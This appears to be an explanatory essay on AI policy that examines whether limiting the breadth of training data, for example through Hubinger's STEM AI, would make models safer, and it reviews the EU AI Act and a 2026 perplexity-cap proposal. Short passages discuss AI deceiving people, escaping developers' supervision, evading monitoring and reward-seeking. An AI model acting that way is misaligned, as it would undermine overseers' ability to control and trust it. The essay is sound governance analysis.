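Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a proposal, STEM AI, to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use interpretability tools to check that the model was not reasoning about anything else. The restriction is meant to keep the model from learning about people, because a model that cannot predict how people think would be less able to deceive them. Hubinger acknowledged that such a model would be useless for work that involves dealing with people.

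Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, sees the greatest danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes the strictest safety rules and legal liability for systems that are strong in all three, and lighter rules for those strong in one or two. A very capable protein model could stay legal because it is neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre would also cap the computation used to train a model at 10^27 operations and limit how fast a model may run. Under this plan, generality helps determine which rules apply to a system, but developers may train on any subject.

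STEM AI is therefore the only one of these proposals that would directly test the link between diverse data and general ability. How much it would improve safety depends on the danger. Removing knowledge of people might make deception harder, but the model would still learn chemistry and biology, the subjects that raise the most concern about weapons.

### What a rule would have to count

If a government required every very large model to be narrow, it would need a definition of breadth that developers could apply before training, and each of the obvious definitions has a loophole.

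| What the rule counts | Its main attraction | How a broad model could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Close to what people mean by breadth | Small shares of a huge dataset still contain a lot of text |
| Modalities, such as text or images | Easy to observe | Text alone covers nearly every subject |
| Tasks | Matches how people describe a specialist | Predicting the next word is one task that contains thousands of others |
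| Environments | Each one is a separate program that the developer can list | A single computer with a web browser allows almost any activity |

Limiting each subject's share of the training data would do little to restrict a large model's generality. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, of which 95% are mathematics and the rest are spread evenly over 20 other subjects. By the entropy measure, this mixture has only 1.4 effective domains. But the remaining 5% comes to 750 billion tokens, more than the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their general language models. To restrict generality, the rule would have to limit the total amount of text from outside the permitted field.

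Someone would then have to decide which field each text belongs to. A mathematics textbook contains English prose, word problems about shopping and perhaps a page on the life of Gauss. If the rule allowed all of this, a model would learn a fair amount about the world from a large enough collection of textbooks. A model trained only on the formulas might not understand questions in ordinary language.

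Small experiments by Goddard and colleagues suggest that limiting how different tasks and environments are matters more than limiting how many there are. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure that difference, and neither G-Vendi nor the behavioural distance between environments is ready for routine use.

A regulator could avoid these problems by testing the finished model. A rule might allow any training data but require a mathematics model to score near chance on law, medicine and history. This would measure generality directly, but the developer would find out whether the model was legal only after paying to train it. A low score can also mislead if the ability is easy to restore, as it was in many of Michaud and colleagues' pruned networks, so testers would have to try further training before accepting the result.

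### Could an outsider check it?

If the developer hands over the real training data, an auditor can check a sample of it. The chance that a sample of n documents contains none from outside the permitted field is

(1 − f)^n

where f is the share of such documents in the whole collection. If f is 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of containing at least one. That is a manageable amount of reading, although 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token collection is still about 15 billion tokens, enough to matter if they are all about one subject.

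Establishing that the model learned from this data and nothing else is harder. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed methods for doing so. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of training and saves copies of the model along the way. A model temporarily predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so an auditor can test whether a saved copy had just been trained on the documents the developer listed for that stage. The methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, but they require developers to show an auditor their data and intermediate models, which companies treat as trade secrets.

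Current disclosure requirements fall well short of this. Under the European Commission's template for public summaries of training data, large developers list the top 10% of the internet domains (web addresses) they collected text from, ranked by the amount of text. Readers can learn little from such a list about how many subjects the text covers, since one online encyclopedia covers most subjects.

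A general model is hard to hide, which is the best reply to doubts about checking. Broad ability requires a large and varied body of text, which is harder to smuggle into the training data than the few pages needed for a dangerous recipe. An auditor could also test the finished model. If a supposed mathematics model could draft a lease or explain the causes of the First World War, the auditor would know that the declared data was incomplete without having read any of it.

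### What a narrow model would give up

How much we would lose by restricting breadth depends a lot on the field. Narrow training has already produced strong specialists in fields such as chess, protein structure and weather forecasting, so we would lose little there. The restriction could even save computation, as Apple's matched data did.

Most paid work is less self-contained. A lawyer advising a hospital needs to understand medicine, money and people's motives, and a programmer has to make sense of a customer's vague complaint. Developers might also exclude a prerequisite by mistake, which in the parity puzzle was enough to prevent learning. Nobody has a list of the prerequisites for legal or engineering work, so developers would have to find them by trial and error, with a long training run for each attempt.

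A restriction would also burden developers unevenly, because a company that complied would sell a less useful product than a rival in a country without the rule. This objection applies to nearly every limit on AI, but it is especially serious here because customers notice breadth immediately.

Supporters can reply that a government could exempt models below a certain size or level of ability. People could then keep the general assistants they already use, and only the most powerful new systems would have to be narrow. Whether this is a good compromise depends on how much of the benefit of stronger AI lies in fields where narrow training works. Hubinger's proposal rests on the hope that science and engineering alone would make the model very valuable. The evidence is mixed, because the systems that now lead in mathematics are general, and nobody has published an attempt to train a model of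 the same scale on mathematics and science alone.

### How breadth could return

A model that began narrow might not stay narrow, and later training is the most direct way to broaden it. After fine-tuning on coding sessions, talkie nearly matched its modern twin on software problems, so a rule that covers only pretraining may not be enough. But the further training in *Deep Ignorance* did not restore the missing biology knowledge, so some gaps are hard to fill.

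Retrieval can supply facts that a model wasn't trained on, as the abstracts did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, but only if the model can already read and reason about unfamiliar text. A model trained only on protein sequences could not use an encyclopedia, while a STEM AI that had learned English from textbooks probably could. Similarly, to use a search engine or a program for running code, a model must be able to write a sensible query and interpret the result.

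Several specialists could also work together, which Drexler expected and regarded as the way to get broad ability safely. But something has to interpret the user's request, divide it up and send each part to the right service. If a general language model does this, as in some of the robot tests, the whole system is general even though most of its parts are narrow. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that commercial pressure works in the same direction, because a system that can choose its own actions will often outperform one that waits for a person to use it.

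A collection of specialists may still be safer than one general model. People can log the messages between services, require approval at particular points, or disconnect one service without stopping the rest, all of which are harder to do inside a single network. A rule could also restrict the complete system, including its tools and databases, but the regulator would then have to monitor how companies use their models as well as how they train them.

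These ways around a restriction would defeat a rule that was supposed to make general systems impossible, but a rule may only need to make them slower or more expensive to build. If the computing power available to a developer grows by a factor of g each year, and a restriction makes a general system k times as expensive, the delay is about

delay in years = log k / log g

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a restriction that raises the compute needed tenfold delays a capability by about 1.7 years. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text would correspond to a little over six years if it applied to general ability and nobody found a shortcut. Better training methods would shorten both delays. A year or two could be valuable if researchers used it to improve methods of control, but the restriction would have to hold throughout, and anyone who broke it would gain a lead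 over those who complied.

### Would a specialist be safer?

Whether a narrow model is safer depends on the field it specialises in. A model that only finds and exploits software flaws may be more dangerous than a general assistant of average ability. Removing unrelated subjects such as history and cookery from its training would not make it safer, because the danger comes from its speciality. The same applies to a biology model that can design viruses. Evo 2's developers seem to have recognised this, since they excluded some viruses from the training data of a model that was already limited to DNA.

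Breadth contributes to some dangers even in these fields. To carry out a biological attack, a person needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to avoid attention. A general model might help with all of these and explain each step to a beginner, whereas a sequence model produces a string of letters that only an expert can use. Likewise, a program that finds software flaws does not write persuasive emails to employees or decide which companies to attack. Narrowness therefore limits who can use a system to do harm and how much of the work it does for them. It offers much less protection against a skilled team that needs help with one difficult step.

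The case for narrowness is stronger for loss of control. A system would need knowledge of computers, people and its own situation to escape its developers' supervision, and a protein-folding model has none of this. But a model specialized in computer security already has one of the most useful skills for escaping, and the text that teaches it about computers also explains how people administer and monitor them.

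It would make sense both to keep a biology model narrow and to filter the most dangerous parts of biology out of its training data. Breadth alone is a poor guide to which specialist models a government should worry about.

### How European law already uses breadth

The European Union already attaches legal duties to generality. Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" for any system that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. The EU's AI Act of 2024 similarly defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. Companies that sell these models have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy on copyright. Models with systemic risk carry additional duties, and the Act presumes that any general-purpose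 model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk.

The definition is based on what a model can do, with large-scale training on unlabelled data included only as a typical example. Companies can't easily tell how much generality is significant, so the European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 with a simpler test. A model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because people use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives language models a wider range of abilities than models in any other modality.

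The test is only indicative. A model that meets it falls outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that misses it can still count if it is general enough. The guidelines' examples of narrow models include those for transcribing speech, increasing image resolution, playing chess or video games, and modelling the weather.

A few models discussed earlier show how the test works. A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

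| Model | Approximate training compute | More than 10^23? | Generates language, images or video? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| The models in *Deep Ignorance* | 2 × 10^22 | No | Yes |
| Talkie | 2 × 10^22 | No | Yes |
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | 2 × 10^24 | Yes | No |

Talkie falls below the threshold because it is small, and ten times as much training on the same collection of old books would put it above. A large STEM AI that answered in English would probably meet both criteria too, although Hubinger proposed it as a restricted system. Neither criterion depends on how varied the training data is.

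Evo 2 shows the opposite problem. It exceeds the compute threshold about twentyfold, but the test does not identify it as general-purpose because it generates DNA. The duties for systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so a specialist biology model could fall outside them however capable it became. Other laws may still apply to what people do with it. The definition is reasonable for its purpose of placing duties on companies whose models end up in many other products. It was not designed to find the most dangerous models, and it does not require anyone to make a model narrower.

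### Limiting results instead of inputs

A rule about training data limits an input, so it can take effect before a dangerous model exists, but it controls the model's abilities only indirectly. A limit on results is closer to what people worry about, and OpenAI proposed one in November 2026.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors of very large collections of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, measured after pretraining. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding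 and monitoring their models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

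A single number looks easier to enforce than a definition of breadth, but it has its own measurement problems. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 980, but one splits it into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,750. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so only the second falls below a minimum of 0.68. Dividing by characters instead would correct this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

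Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, so it passes every limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and datasets, and try to draw out hidden abilities with further training. Enforcing a limit on results would then require nearly the same access as enforcing a limit on data.

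### Kaplan's reply and the shift to reinforcement learning

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objects that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

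Kaplan adds that developers could easily worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker. The more important objection is that if a rule limits only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track what the fully trained model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

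Developers have already shifted once from larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning, without any rule requiring it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes this shift, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) takes OpenAI's loss figures as evidence that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, although pretraining has since begun to improve again. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several countries relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce more capable models, just as companies were moving to other methods.

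A cap on the breadth of pretraining data would create much the same incentive. A developer that could not pretrain on law, medicine and commerce could build reinforcement learning environments in which a model practises legal, medical and commercial tasks. Leading developers already train models in very large numbers of environments, and a rule about text would not cover them. Shifting breadth from text to reinforcement learning could make matters worse if varied environments favour reward-seeking, as Apollo Research's framework predicts.

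Unlike a cap on loss, a cap on breadth would force developers to start reinforcement learning from a narrow model. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally, and a model that has never read a contract will seldom draft a good one by chance. Even with broad pretraining, Xi and colleagues' agents gained little outside the environment they trained in, and a narrow model might gain even less. Developers could respond by adding demonstrations written by general models, as Chai did with coding sessions, so the rule would have to cover that data too.

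Larsen and colleagues support a cap on loss despite its gaps, because it would slow progress and create a standard that companies could later extend. They also think it plausible that further post-training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a breadth restriction on new models would come late, because developers could keep training the general models they already have. Unless the restriction also covered further training of those models, it would mainly hold back companies that had not yet built one.
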